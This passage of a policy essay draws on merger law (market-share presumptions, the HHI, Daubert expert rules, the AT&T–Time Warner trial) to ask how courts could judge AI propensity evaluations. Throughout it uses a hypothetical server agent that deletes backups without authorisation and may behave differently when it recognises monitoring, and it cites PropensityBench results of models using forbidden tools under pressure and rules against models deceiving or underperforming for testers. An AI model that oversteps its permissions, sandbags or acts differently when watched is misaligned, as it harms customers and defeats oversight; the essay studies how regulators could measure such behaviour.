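### A presumption from market share

A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court gave companies a firmer test in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), a case about a merger between two large Philadelphia banks. The Court acknowledged that it had to predict future competition from data that were "both complex and elusive". It also wanted businesses to be able to plan, and it didn't want every trial to become an open-ended economic inquiry, so it created a shortcut. If a merger gives one firm an "undue percentage share" of the market and significantly increases concentration, a court must block it unless there is evidence "clearly showing" that the merger is unlikely to harm competition.

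The merged bank would have had at least 30 percent of commercial banking in the area, and the combined share of the two largest banks would have risen from about 44 to 59 percent. The Court decided that this was enough, without deriving the 30 percent from a formula. Scholars had proposed lines at 20 and 25 percent, and the Court declined to choose among them because the merged bank would have exceeded them all. It added that a merger below 30 percent could still be unlawful.

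The share also depended on how the Court defined the market. Large borrowers could go to New York for a loan, while small customers rarely went far from home. One witness said that nobody in Philadelphia would cross Broad Street for an extra half a percent of interest. The merged bank would have had a tiny share of a national market, and the two banks might not have competed at all if the market were only a few streets. The Court chose the four counties around the city, called this a "workable compromise", and rounded the banks' share down to allow for several unmeasured factors.

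A merging company can therefore lower its measured share by arguing for a broader market, much as the server agent's developer could lower the agent's measured deletion rate by choosing easier test situations. Lawyers still argue at length about what the market includes, because that often determines whether the presumption applies.

The banks failed to rebut the presumption. Their officers testified that competition was vigorous and would remain so, but the Court gave this testimony little weight because they offered no concrete reasons. The banks also argued that unhappy customers could turn to the 40 other banks in the area. The Court replied that customers have alternatives in every market short of an outright monopoly, and that waiting until 10, 20 or 30 more banks had disappeared would defeat the law's purpose. Testimony from an AI developer's engineers that their agent was generally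 careful would likewise deserve little weight if they gave no concrete reasons.

### How companies learned to rebut it

Eleven years later, in *United States v. General Dynamics Corp.* (1974), the government lost a merger case in the U.S. Supreme Court even though its statistics were accurate. Its figures for past coal production showed a concentrated industry and a merger that would concentrate it further. But one of the companies, United Electric, had almost no coal left to sell, because it had either used up its reserves or promised them to large customers under long-term contracts. The Court decided by five votes to four that United Electric was too weak to matter much to future competition, despite its past production.

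Past sales are often a decent guide to a company's future strength. *Rebutting the Structural Inference*, a chapter on this part of merger law, notes that sales in industries other than coal came largely from things like brand recognition and distribution systems, which a court could reasonably expect to last. The government wrongly assumed that coal worked the same way. A test score can fail to predict an AI system's behavior for a similar reason, if whatever produced the score is missing at the customer's site.

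The Court also accepted evidence from after the purchase, which judges usually distrust. A company that knows the government is watching can keep its prices down until the case is over, so the absence of harm so far proves little. The evidence about coal was different because it showed that United Electric was "not merely disinclined, but unable" to compete for new contracts.

This is very close to the distinction between propensity and capability, and it suggests which rebuttals an AI regulator should take seriously. The server agent's record of deleting nothing since release is, alone, the weaker kind of evidence, particularly if the agent may recognise when it is monitored. If the developer shows that the agent has no permission to touch the backups and no way to get it, the test result hardly matters for that product.

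In 1990 a federal appeals court set out the order of argument that American merger cases now generally follow. The D.C. Circuit's *U.S. v. Baker Hughes Inc* (1990) concerned two makers of underground drilling rigs. Clarence Thomas wrote the opinion for a panel that included Ruth Bader Ginsburg, both of them still a few years or less from the Supreme Court. The argument has three steps:

1. The government shows that the merger would lead to undue concentration in a particular market. The court then presumes that it would substantially lessen competition.
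2. The companies must produce evidence against the presumption.
3. If they succeed, the government must produce more evidence of harm, and it has to persuade the court on the case as a whole.

The government had wanted a much harder second step, in which companies could win only by clearly showing that new competitors would enter the market quickly and effectively. The D.C. Circuit rejected this standard, saying that requiring a "clear showing" would in effect shift the burden of persuasion to the companies, and that ease of entry was only one of many relevant facts. In this case, the market figures were misleading and drilling-rig buyers were sophisticated. The government lost because it had produced no evidence beyond its statistics.

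This made the presumption noticeably weaker than it had been in 1963, when the Supreme Court required evidence "clearly showing" that there would be no harm. The opinion that weakened it still requires a stronger rebuttal when the initial case is stronger, so companies with a very large combined share need strong evidence to overcome the presumption.

### Putting a number on concentration

To judge whether concentration is "undue," antitrust authorities measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with thousands of tiny firms scores close to zero.

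Suppose five firms have shares of 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15 percent. The index is

30² + 20² + 20² + 15² + 15² = 900 + 400 + 400 + 225 + 225 = 2,150

If a firm with 20 percent merges with one that has 15, the new firm has 35 percent:

30² + 35² + 20² + 15² = 900 + 1,225 + 400 + 225 = 2,750

The merger has added 600 points, which is twice the product of the two merging firms' shares (2 × 20 × 15), because (*a* + *b*)² is larger than *a*² + *b*² by 2*ab*. An official can therefore work out the increase without knowing the other three firms' shares, but needs them to work out the total.

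In their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the two federal antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 percent of the market. The example is well above all of these thresholds. It would also have exceeded those in the agencies' 2010 guidelines, which required an index above 2,500 and an increase of more than 200 points.

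The choice of threshold matters more for a milder merger. Suppose seven firms have market shares of 20, 20, 15, 15, 10, 10 and 10 percent, which gives an index of 1,550. If a firm with 15 percent merges with one with 10 percent, the index rises by 300 to 1,850. The agencies would presume harm today but would not have in 2022, because they have since lowered their thresholds to roughly the levels they used from the 1980s until 2010. They chose to risk more false positives in order to have fewer false negatives.

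They could do this without Congress because the guidelines only describe how the agencies plan to enforce the law. Courts don't have to follow them, as Akin Gump's *The Agencies Release Consolidated Merger Guidelines* (2023) points out. The Congressional Research Service (2024) described the 2023 version as a sign of more aggressive enforcement. Many lawyers expected the Trump administration to drop it, but both agencies confirmed in February 2025 that it would stay in effect, according to WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025).

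In October 2025, Covington wrote in *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* that it was too early to tell how much the guidelines would change courts' analysis. The FTC was still using them in January 2026, and one of its lawyers said they were helping it assess mergers between AI companies (Brown, 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*).

### The procedure that buys time

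A presumption isn't much use if the authorities hear about a merger a year after it happened. For decades, the FTC asked Congress to require advance notice of mergers, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Brown Shoe* that these requests had so far failed. Undoing a completed merger could take many years. The government needed 17 years to reverse the El Paso Natural Gas Company's 1957 purchase of a pipeline firm. By the time a merger is undone, the companies have usually combined their staff, closed offices and shared their secrets.

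Congress required advance notice of large mergers in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. In 2026, the requirement usually covers deals worth more than about $130 million. Both companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, normally for 30 days, before closing the deal. Most deals then go ahead. Smaller deals don't need a notice, but Section 7 still applies to them.

If officials are worried about a deal, they send a "second request" for far more documents and data. The companies can't complete the deal until both have complied and a further waiting period, usually another 30 days, has passed. Officials do this for only around 2 percent of notified deals in a typical year, and the rest get only the initial review. The Justice Department has also been trying to narrow second requests. In July 2026 it announced a "targeted" second request (Law360, *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's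 New, Faster Merger Review Option*) and a new model timetable meant to focus investigators on the key issues early (Law360, *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews*).

An agency that still objects has to go to court. It usually asks first for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the companies from merging until a full trial. The judge considers how likely the government is to win and what the public would lose from a delay. Companies that lose at this stage often abandon the merger, because their financing and contract could expire before the trial ends.

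The FTC could traditionally hold the full trial before its own administrative judge, but by September 2026 it had moved to challenging mergers only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. A temporary order under an AI law might also amount to a ban in practice for the start-up with two months of money.

A quick ruling helps both sides in a merger case. In *Baker Hughes*, the government got a temporary restraining order in December 1989, the trial took place the following February, and the appeals court ruled in July. The companies had already completed the merger by then, because the appeals court had refused to block it during the appeal. Seven months is quick for a lawsuit that reaches an appeals court, but it is slow for an AI regulator, because a developer might well have replaced the model by the time the judges ruled.

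Many disputes end in a settlement, often through *divestiture*, in which the companies sell part of the business to protect competition. In the five-firm example, suppose the merged firm sells a business with 10 percent of the market to a company from outside the market. The shares become 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10, and the index is 2,250. That is exactly 100 above its level before the merger, so the presumption, which requires an increase of more than 100, does not apply. If the merged firm instead sold the business to the rival that already has 30 percent, the index would be 2,850, which is worse than the merger with no sale. A remedy therefore needs to be checked as carefully as the merger, as would a lock on deletion that the agent's developer offered to install.

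Federal officials reached several merger settlements in the first half of 2026, according to Law360's *States Stepping Up Merger Work In First Half Of 2026* (2026). Meanwhile, state attorneys general brought more challenges of their own, including to Paramount's deal for Warner Bros. Discovery.

Courts also limit how much information the government can demand at the start. In October 2024 the FTC issued a rule replacing the merger notification form, which had hardly changed since 1978. The new form added 20 categories of documents and information and tripled the estimated cost of complying, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes Down New HSR Form* (2026). A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in February 2026. According to National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026), the court found that the FTC had not supported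 its claim that the new form was "necessary and appropriate" for spotting illegal deals.

On March 19 an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling that invalidated the new merger notification form, so companies can use the old form again (Ciani-Dausch, Schwartz and Belin, *Fifth Circuit Denies FTC’s Motion to Stay Ruling That Invalidated New HSR*, 2026). Later that month, while the FTC's appeal was still pending, the FTC and the Justice Department announced a public inquiry into whether the reporting requirements work (Epstein Becker Green, *Fifth Circuit Denies FTC’s Request for Stay in Case Contesting Revised HSR*, 2026).

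The case depended on the wording of one statute, but an American AI regulator should still take it seriously. If an agency ordered every developer to run 300,000 tests before release, a developer could sue on similar grounds, and the agency would want evidence that the extra tests catch dangerous systems that 3,000 tests miss.

### How sure the decision-maker has to be

In American merger cases, the government must persuade the court that a merger more likely than not creates a reasonable probability of harm to competition. "More likely than not" is the ordinary civil standard of proof. Courts have not assigned a percentage to "reasonable probability", and judges probably don't all have the same figure in mind.

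For an AI system the two probabilities are easier to separate. One is the server agent's rate of 2 deletions in 1,000 tests, and the other is the 92 percent probability that its true rate is above 1 in 1,000. A statute that banned agents "likely to cause harm" would not make clear which of these had to be high. The ban would cover almost no agents if it applied only to those likely to delete the backups in any given task, but a great many if it applied to those likely to do so at least once in 10,000 daily tasks.

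In the European Union, courts have disagreed about how likely harm must be before the European Commission can block a merger. In 2016 the Commission stopped the owner of the mobile network Three from buying its British rival O2. The EU's General Court overturned that decision in 2020, partly because it thought the Commission had to show a "strong probability" of harm. In *Commission v CK Telecoms* (2023), the higher Court of Justice rejected this standard. The Commission needs to show only that a merger is more likely than not to significantly impede effective competition, even when its economic theory is complicated. The same standard applies when it approves a merger. This makes sense if wrongly blocking a merger is about as bad as wrongly allowing one, but that assumption is much less natural for an AI system that could cause a catastrophe.

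The European Commission was due to finish a major revision of its merger rules by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*. Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies* reports that the draft guidelines make efficiencies, meaning benefits such as lower costs, central to the assessment of a merger.

The United Kingdom sets a lower standard for investigating a merger in depth than for blocking it. In the first phase, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asks whether there is a realistic prospect that the merger will substantially lessen competition. The probability can be well below 50 percent, as long as it is more than fanciful. If the CMA finds such a prospect, it generally opens a longer, second-phase investigation unless the companies offer a good enough remedy. To block the merger after that investigation,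 it must conclude that the merger is more likely than not to substantially lessen competition.

| System | Decision | How probable harm must be | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Block the merger | A reasonable probability | Federal court |
| European Union | Block or approve | More likely than not | European Commission, with review by the EU's courts |
| United Kingdom, first phase | Investigate further | A realistic prospect | CMA |
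| United Kingdom, second phase | Block the merger | More likely than not | CMA, with review by a tribunal |

The British approach is probably the most useful of these for AI, because it takes less evidence to justify a closer look than to justify a ban. On the earlier figures, there is a 12 percent probability that the server agent deletes backups in more than 1 in 200 tasks like the tests. No regulator should ban the agent on that basis, but it could well count as a realistic prospect, and if the agent was about to run hospital servers, another month of tests would be a modest delay. If the limit were 1 in 500, the probability would be 68 percent. That would meet the European standard as the Court of Justice left it, though perhaps not the one the General Court wanted.

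### What made the presumption acceptable

Companies and judges could accept a presumption based on market share because officials could measure the share before the merger, economists could explain why a high share might lead to harm, and the companies could show that their own case was different. AI propensity tests don't have all three of these advantages to the same degree.

Harmful tendencies in AI systems are well suited to measurement because engineers can repeat a test as often as they like, but the scores change too easily. When PropensityBench gave forbidden tools more harmless-sounding names, one model's score rose almost fourfold. Antitrust lawyers argue about which market to measure, but once they agree on the market shares, they all calculate the same HHI. There is no equally settled way to calculate how deceptive a model is.

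The theory for predicting harm is much weaker for AI systems than for mergers. In *Philadelphia National Bank*, the U.S. Supreme Court could rely on what it called "common ground among most economists", that competition is likely to be greatest when there are many sellers with small shares. This gave the judges a reason to expect concentration to raise prices, although whether it does is a further question, which economists have studied in completed mergers. Losing backups is clearly bad, but there is no theory of why the server agent deletes them. Such a theory would help to predict whether the agent will do the same for customers. For a tendency such as "power-seeking", it is also unclear how the behaviour in the test would lead to an actual injury.

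A law can provide a right to rebut, and an AI developer would have more ways to use it than a merging company has. The developer could repeat the tests on tasks from customers' logs, or remove the agent's access to backups. But a weak theory makes rebuttals hard to judge. The evidence about coal reserves was persuasive because everyone understood why a company with no coal to sell can't hold down the price of coal. If a developer says that its agent deleted the backups only because the test server had an unusual folder structure, a judge has no comparable way to tell whether that is the real reason. The best available check would be to change the folders and run the tests again.

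Merger law therefore reasonably supports a presumption about specific, damaging acts, such as deleting files without permission, where officials can count the acts and the harm follows directly. It gives much less support for a presumption about "misalignment" or "power-seeking" in general. A judge applying that broader presumption today would have a long list of relevant facts and no agreed way to weigh them, much as judges did after *Brown Shoe*.

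## When a prediction is good enough to count as evidence

A presumption based on market shares gets the government through only the first step of a merger case. Once the companies produce evidence against it, both sides usually bring in economists to predict what the merger would do to prices, and the judge has to decide whom to believe. Rose (2025) points out in *Mergers and Monopolies* that judges rarely have experience with economics. Most would find an expert on AI testing just as hard to assess. American courts have rules about which expert predictions they may rely on, and the same rules would apply to expert testimony that an AI agent tends to delete backups.

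### From sales data to a predicted price

Suppose two rival firms each sell coffee at $10 a bag, and each bag costs $6 to make and deliver, leaving a margin of $4, or 40 percent. If the first firm raises its price, it loses some sales, and 20 percent of those go to the second firm. Before a merger, the first firm earns nothing from the sales that go to its rival. After a merger, the merged firm earns $4 on each of them, or an average of 80 cents for every bag the first brand loses.

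Economists call this *upward pricing pressure*. When the two products have the same price, the formula is

pressure (as a share of price) = share of lost sales that go to the other product × the other product's margin = 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%

The merged firm has about the same reason to raise the price of the first coffee as it would if each bag cost 80 cents more to make. If it passes on half of that increase, the price rises by 40 cents, or 4 percent. If the merger also makes each bag 80 cents cheaper to make, the two effects roughly cancel.

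This calculation is quick, but it ignores how other firms respond. *Merger simulation* (Waehrer, 2012) describes a merger between two sellers of corn seed in South Africa, Pioneer and Pannar. The measure was not useful there because the formula leaves out the merger's effect on how their main rival, Monsanto, would set its prices.

A merger simulation does include rivals' responses. It usually has four steps:

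1. Economists estimate demand, meaning how much each product's sales fall when its price rises and which products the customers buy instead. They use checkout data, surveys and the companies' own documents.
2. They choose a model of competition. The usual one for branded goods is the *Bertrand* model, in which each firm sets the most profitable price it can, given its rivals' prices. The market is in equilibrium when no firm wants to change its price.
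3. They work backwards to find the costs that would make today's prices the most profitable ones. For a firm with one product, the margin should equal 1 divided by the percentage of sales it loses when it raises its price by 1 percent. If that figure is 2.5 for the coffee, the margin should be 40 percent and the cost $6.
4. They put the two merging products under one owner and calculate the new equilibrium. The predicted effect is the difference between the new prices and the old ones.

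A simulation can distinguish between mergers that look identical on market shares. In one of Waehrer's examples, four firms bid for contracts, and two of them, each with a quarter of the market, merge. The HHI rises by 1,250 points whatever the firms' margins are, but the predicted effect is 2 percent if their margins are 10 percent and 7 percent if their margins are 40 percent.

### What federal courts require of an expert

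In federal court, an expert can give an opinion only if the judge finds it reliable enough to hear. The modern test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families claimed that an anti-nausea drug taken during pregnancy had caused their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told trial judges to act as gatekeepers and suggested five questions:

- Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
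- Have other specialists reviewed it, for instance before publication?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Are there standards that control how people use it?
- Do specialists in the field generally accept it?

The Court intended these questions as a flexible guide. It also required the testimony to fit the facts of the dispute, so a sound method applied to the wrong problem isn't enough. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), it held that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the expert's conclusion is too large. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's gatekeeping duty to every kind of expert, including economists, and the duty would also cover AI testers.

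Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets four requirements for expert testimony. The expert's knowledge must help the court, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the opinion must apply them reliably to the case. An amendment effective December 1, 2023 made explicit that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony "more likely than not" meets all four. The committee behind the amendment thought many judges had been admitting poorly supported opinions and leaving juries to discount them.

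A judge who doubts a forecast can exclude it, or can hear it and give it little weight. Merger trials have no jury, so the same judge decides whether to admit the forecast and how much weight to give it, and has less reason to exclude it at the start. Rule 702 doesn't bind an agency that is still investigating, but an agency that relies on a poor forecast may still lose in court.

### A model has to explain the past first

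Werden, Froeb and Scheffman (2004), in *A Daubert Discipline for Merger Simulation*, worked out what these rules should mean for economists who predict mergers' effects. At the time, Werden was at the Justice Department and Froeb was head of economics at the FTC. They couldn't give a judge an error rate, because hardly anybody had compared simulations with what completed mergers did to prices. They proposed examining how the economist had built the model instead. The economist should justify every choice likely to affect the result significantly, or provide a *sensitivity analysis*, which shows how the prediction changes when the choice does.

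The usual justification for relying on a prediction is that the model fits the industry. Werden and colleagues consider it a serious mistake to predict the future with a model before checking that it explains the past. They think it should explain the average price over a year, but not necessarily every weekly change. In the coffee example, the model implies that a bag costs the firm $6. If the firm's accounts show a cost of $9, the model is wrong about how the firm sets prices now, and there is little reason to trust it about prices after a merger. Sometimes the model implies a cost below zero, which is impossible, so it can be rejected without checking the accounts.

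In *Concord Boat v. Brunswick* (2000), an appeals court overturned a substantial damages award because the economic model behind it failed this check. Boat builders had sued Brunswick, which made boat engines, claiming that its discounts and other conduct shut out competitors. Their economist's model implied that Brunswick would have had 50 percent of the market without the disputed conduct, and attributed any share above that to the conduct. But Brunswick had already held 75 percent before the conduct began, and the court found that the model did not reflect the economic reality of the industry. The model used a standard theory, and the economist might have passed the check in a different market.

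Available facts can't justify some choices, such as the shape of the demand curve, which has to describe how customers would respond to prices much higher than any they have seen. Werden and colleagues plot four standard curves that nearly coincide around a price of 4. If a merger creates a monopoly, the price rises to 5 under one curve and to 8 under another. In the coffee example, assuming that the firm passes on half of the 80 cents fits a straight-line demand curve and gives a predicted increase of 4 percent. If customers' sensitivity to price instead stays the same as the price rises, the firm passes on more than the full 80 cents, and the predicted increase is about 13 percent.

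There are two good ways to deal with uncertainty about the shape of the demand curve. The government can use the curve that predicts the smaller price increase, so that the uncertainty favours the companies. Or the economist can calculate how far the merged firm's costs would have to fall to prevent any price increase. This figure doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, because it assumes the price stays the same.

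For a proposed merger of the telephone companies Sprint and WorldCom, Werden and colleagues varied two uncertain estimates of demand and got predicted average price increases of roughly 0.4 to 1.2 percent. A judge could see from this range that the prediction was uncertain by a factor of about three. The size of the increase matters much more than the fact that every figure was positive, because the assumptions of such models usually guarantee that they predict some increase.

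### AT&T and Time Warner

In 2017 the Justice Department sued to stop AT&T, which owned the satellite broadcaster DirecTV, from buying Time Warner. Time Warner's Turner division sold channels such as CNN and TNT to DirecTV and its rivals. AT&T and Time Warner were mostly at different stages of the same industry, so the deal didn't change any market share. The government therefore had no presumption of harm to rely on and had to predict the harm directly.

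When the Justice Department sued to block AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, it argued that the merger would help Time Warner's Turner networks charge more to distributors that competed with AT&T's DirecTV. If Turner and a rival distributor can't agree on a fee, the distributor loses Turner's channels, and some of its subscribers leave. Some of those subscribers would switch to DirecTV, so after the merger Turner's owner would lose less from a failed negotiation. Turner could therefore hold out for higher fees, which the distributors would partly pass on to customers.

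The economist Carl Shapiro turned this theory into a model. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. AT&T, Inc., et al* (2019), the model predicted that rival distributors would pay $587 million a year more for Turner's channels and that AT&T would save $352 million. After the rivals passed on part of their added costs and AT&T passed on part of its savings, consumers would pay $286 million a year more, or about 27 cents a month for each subscriber.

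The prediction depended on three main inputs, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2018) found all of them poorly supported.

The first was the share of subscribers that a distributor would lose in a long blackout of Turner's channels. No such blackout had ever happened, so Shapiro had to infer the figure. He chose 9 percent. His most important source was a set of slides that consultants had made for Charter, a rival of AT&T. An earlier version of the slides had given 5 percent for current customers and 6 percent for prospective ones. Soon after a meeting with Charter, the consultants raised the figures to 9 and 10 percent, for Turner alone. Shapiro didn't know about the change when he first used the slides. At trial he agreed that using the original figures would largely eliminate the predicted net increase in distributors' costs.

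A survey offered as support for the 9 percent asked people how likely they were to switch providers and counted a "very slight possibility" as a 10 percent chance. An expert for AT&T pointed out that someone might see a very slight possibility of an accident on the drive from Washington to Baltimore without thinking the chance was 10 percent.

The second input was the share of departing subscribers who would go to AT&T instead of giving up pay television. Shapiro assumed about 10 percent would give it up, and AT&T's experts said the figure was nearer 20 percent. The third input was AT&T's profit on a new subscriber. Shapiro used $1,324, an average from 2016, but by June 2017 the profit had fallen to $821.

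Shapiro also left out Turner's existing contracts, which would hold down most of its fees until about 2021. He argued that the contracts would expire and that the model was meant to show the merger's long-run effect on incentives. That was a reasonable purpose, but the government also used the model to estimate the harm in dollars for particular years.

The trial record shows what happened to the 27 cents when the experts changed one thing at a time:

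| Change to the model | Predicted change per subscriber per month |
|---|---|
| None | 27 cents more |
| Average 2017 profit figures in place of 2016 ones | about 13 cents more |
| One large distributor's existing contract included | about 5 cents more |
| 20 percent give up pay television, not 10 percent | 6 cents less |

This closely resembles the sensitivity analysis that Werden and colleagues had recommended, except that much of it came from the other side's lawyers and experts. A model is weak evidence of either harm or benefit if its prediction changes from one to the other when a single input varies within a plausible range. The judge compared the model's complexity to that of a Rube Goldberg machine, but its inputs were a bigger problem.

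AT&T's economist, Dennis Carlton, studied earlier cases in which one company owned both a distributor and a programmer, and found no statistically significant effect on channel prices. Executives who had represented such companies testified that common ownership had not affected their negotiations. Turner had also offered about 1,000 distributors a right to arbitration for seven years, during which it could not black out their channels. Shapiro conceded that taking the offer into account would require a completely different model.

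The judge ruled for AT&T. The U.S. Department of Justice argued on appeal that Shapiro's inputs were reasonable and that the judge had been wrong to reject them. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in February 2019. It could overturn findings of fact only if they were clearly wrong, and it acknowledged that the judge had made "some problematic statements". In particular, he had focused on whether a long blackout would ever happen, although the theory requires only that threatening one becomes less costly to Turner's owner.

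The judge accepted bargaining theory in general but rejected its specific prediction for this merger. The case is sometimes taken as a victory of facts over theory, which is a bit too simple, although he did quote a line that theory "cannot trump facts". Some of the facts were also open to question. The executives worked for companies with an interest in the outcome. In the most recent of Carlton's earlier cases, Comcast's merger with NBC Universal, Comcast had accepted arbitration conditions that could have kept prices down. The government's main failure was having no comparable evidence from real negotiations.

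The government did better in its case against an alliance between American Airlines and JetBlue, which a judge struck down in 2023. As Rose describes, the government's expert simulated the alliance's effect on fares using estimated demand and the Bertrand model. The expert then measured how fares had changed when JetBlue started or stopped flying a route, and got similar results. The two methods depend on different assumptions, so it's unlikely that both were wrong by the same amount.

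### The EU's standards for AI evaluations

The EU's Code of Practice has its own quality standards for tests of AI models, in Appendix 3 of its safety chapter. Samwald and colleagues require developers who sign the Code to make sure that their full evaluations have three qualities:

- *Internal validity* means that the result is accurate for the test setting. A developer can show this with large samples, repeated runs with different prompts, close reading of what the model did, and checks on whoever labels the results.
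- *External validity* means that the result is a suitable guide to behaviour outside the test. The developer can document how the test differs from real use and how varied its situations are.
- *Reproducibility* means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The developer can give these to the AI Office or have an independent group repeat the test.

Internal validity roughly corresponds to the requirement in American evidence law for reliable methods and enough data, and external validity to the requirement of fit. The Code is more specific about the people involved. Testers need suitable qualifications, such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience, and should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. But it has no direct equivalent of the error-rate factor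 in *Daubert*. There is also no opposing lawyer, and the developer is the first to judge whether its own evaluation is good enough.

Appendix 3 also covers *elicitation*, which means bringing out everything a model can do, for example by giving it better tools, more computing time or extra training. Developers must use methods that minimise the risk that a model underperforms or deceives its testers. These methods must also match what a malicious user could achieve and how customers are expected to use the model.

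These two aims fit together fairly well for a capability, because a regulator wants to know the most that the model could do, but they can conflict for a propensity. If testers try everything they can to make the server agent delete backups, they learn how bad its behaviour can get, but not how often it deletes them when a customer asks for more disk space. The conflict is easy to miss because Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as enhancing a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", which groups the two together. A court would need to know which aim a test had served. Much of the work on this part of the Code is about capabilities. For instance, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' reporting with the requirement, in areas such as hacking and biological weapons.

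### Cross-examining PropensityBench

Suppose a regulator wants to restrict a server agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini, and its main evidence is the model's PropensityBench score. Under pressure, o4-mini used a forbidden tool in 15.8 percent of the scenarios. The model is obsolete, and Sehwag and colleagues did not propose their benchmark for this purpose. But the benchmark makes an unusually good example because they published results under several conditions.

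The developer's lawyer would probably object first that the permitted tool always failed in the test scenarios, so a model could finish its task only by breaking the rules. A merger simulation that leaves out every reason for prices to fall has a similar weakness. The regulator's expert could reasonably reply that the test did not predetermine the result, because o4-mini could also give up, and it did not use the forbidden tool in about 84 percent of the scenarios.

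The lawyer might then object that many of the scenarios had nothing to do with servers. This objection could backfire, because the model's score was about seven times as high in the cybersecurity scenarios as in the biosecurity ones, and the cybersecurity scenarios are closer to the agent's work.

The developer would do much better on the questions about wording. Renaming the forbidden tools raised o4-mini's score by 43.5 percentage points, from 15.8 to 59.3 percent. With 979 scenarios, the sampling error is at most about 3 points if the scenarios are independent, so a report that gave only that error would make the score look far more certain than it is.

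The kind of sensitivity analysis Werden and colleagues propose would show that this problem is worse for some models than for others. If the legal limit were 30 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro would exceed it in all three published conditions, but o4-mini would exceed it only under pressure with harmless-sounding tool names. Whether o4-mini exceeded the limit would therefore depend on what the testers called the tools.

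The same check applies to comparisons between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored worse than Claude Sonnet 4 in every condition. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored better than o4-mini without pressure but far worse under it, so an expert who called either one "safer" would have to specify whether they meant with or without pressure.

The next consideration is the grader, the person or program that decides whether each run counts as misbehaviour. PropensityBench has an advantage because it counts calls to a forbidden tool, which a computer can record with few mistakes. The meaning of a call is less certain, since a weak model might have picked that tool only because it was easier to use.

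Grading is much harder for behaviour such as deception, and even a low error rate can badly distort a measurement of something rare. Suppose another language model reads the logs of 1,000 runs of the server agent, looking for deletions that nobody authorised. It catches the two real cases but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other runs. That makes about 12 reported deletions, so the agent appears six times as dangerous as it is. An engineer can find the false reports by reading the 12 logs in an afternoon. Finding cases that the grader missed takes longer, because somebody has to read a good sample of the other 988.

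The benchmark's main weakness is its fit with real use. Most server tasks don't involve a permitted tool that never works and pressure from increasingly angry executives, and the regulator's expert would need other data to estimate how many do. The expert would also have to address the possibility that the model recognised some scenarios as tests.

The lawyer could finish by asking whether the test explains what has already happened, the question that decided *Concord Boat*. If an earlier version of the agent has been on sale for a year, the regulator can run the same test on that version and compare the result with customers' logs. If the test predicts a forbidden action in one task out of six, but the agent has taken one in only one task out of 10,000, the test doesn't fit that agent. Without such a comparison, even careful testers can't give the error rate that courts consider under *Daubert*.

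PropensityBench would do reasonably well on the other *Daubert* questions. Other researchers can test its claims, and its methods are public. But there are no settled standards for how much pressure to apply or what to call a tool. Under the Code, it would be strong on sample size and varied conditions but weak on external validity. Reproducing an old result requires the old model, which the developer could retire. A court should therefore order the developer to keep a working copy of any version in dispute.

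### What a court could accept now

A court could already accept an evaluation as evidence of what a particular version of a system did under described conditions. According to the engineers' logs, the server agent deleted backups in 2 of 1,000 routine tasks without anyone asking it to. This proves that the behaviour can occur without a request, and gives a rate for tasks like those in the test. An expert can explain how the test worked, and the developer can repeat it. Comparisons between two systems are also acceptable if their conclusions stay the same when the testers change the wording, the pressure and the tools.

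A forecast of what the agent will do to customers needs more support. The tasks should come from customers' logs, in realistic proportions, and the testers should vary details that the agent might be reacting to, such as file names. People should check the grader's decisions. Ideally, the test's results for an earlier version should also match that version's record, as the JetBlue simulation matched what had happened to fares. An expert with this evidence could reasonably testify about the agent's likely rate of harmful behavior in ordinary use and give a range.

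A court should exclude a benchmark average offered as an estimate of how often a system misbehaves in real use. It should also exclude a score that falls above or below the legal limit depending on an arbitrary choice of wording, unless the expert can show which wording customers' systems use. Testimony that a model is "deceptive" or "power-seeking" should be inadmissible if it relies on a grader that no one has checked. Results from a different version of the model should be inadmissible unless there is evidence that the tendency survived the update. The same rules should apply to developers, so a developer that offers 3,000 test runs without misbehavior as proof of safety has to show that the runs resemble real use.

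Some doubt about fit will often be impossible to remove. Just as economists ask how far costs would have to fall, a court can ask how wrong the test would have to be to change the result. Suppose the legal limit is 1 deletion in 10,000 ordinary tasks, and the engineers extend their test to 10,000 runs and see 20 deletions. Allowing for chance, the agent's rate in the test is at least about 12 in 10,000. The agent would comply with the limit only if the test exaggerated its real rate at least twelvefold, and the developer should have to explain why it would. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the test would need to exaggerate by only about a fifth, which might happen just because the folder names in the test differ from those in ordinary use.

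## What completed mergers show about the accuracy of predictions

In 2004, Werden and his co-authors had no error rate to offer judges. Since then, researchers have compared predictions about completed mergers with the prices customers paid afterward. A study that measures the effects of a completed merger is called a *merger retrospective*. The FTC keeps a public list of them, which includes only studies that use data from before and after the merger and address how it affected competition.

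### Measuring what a merger did

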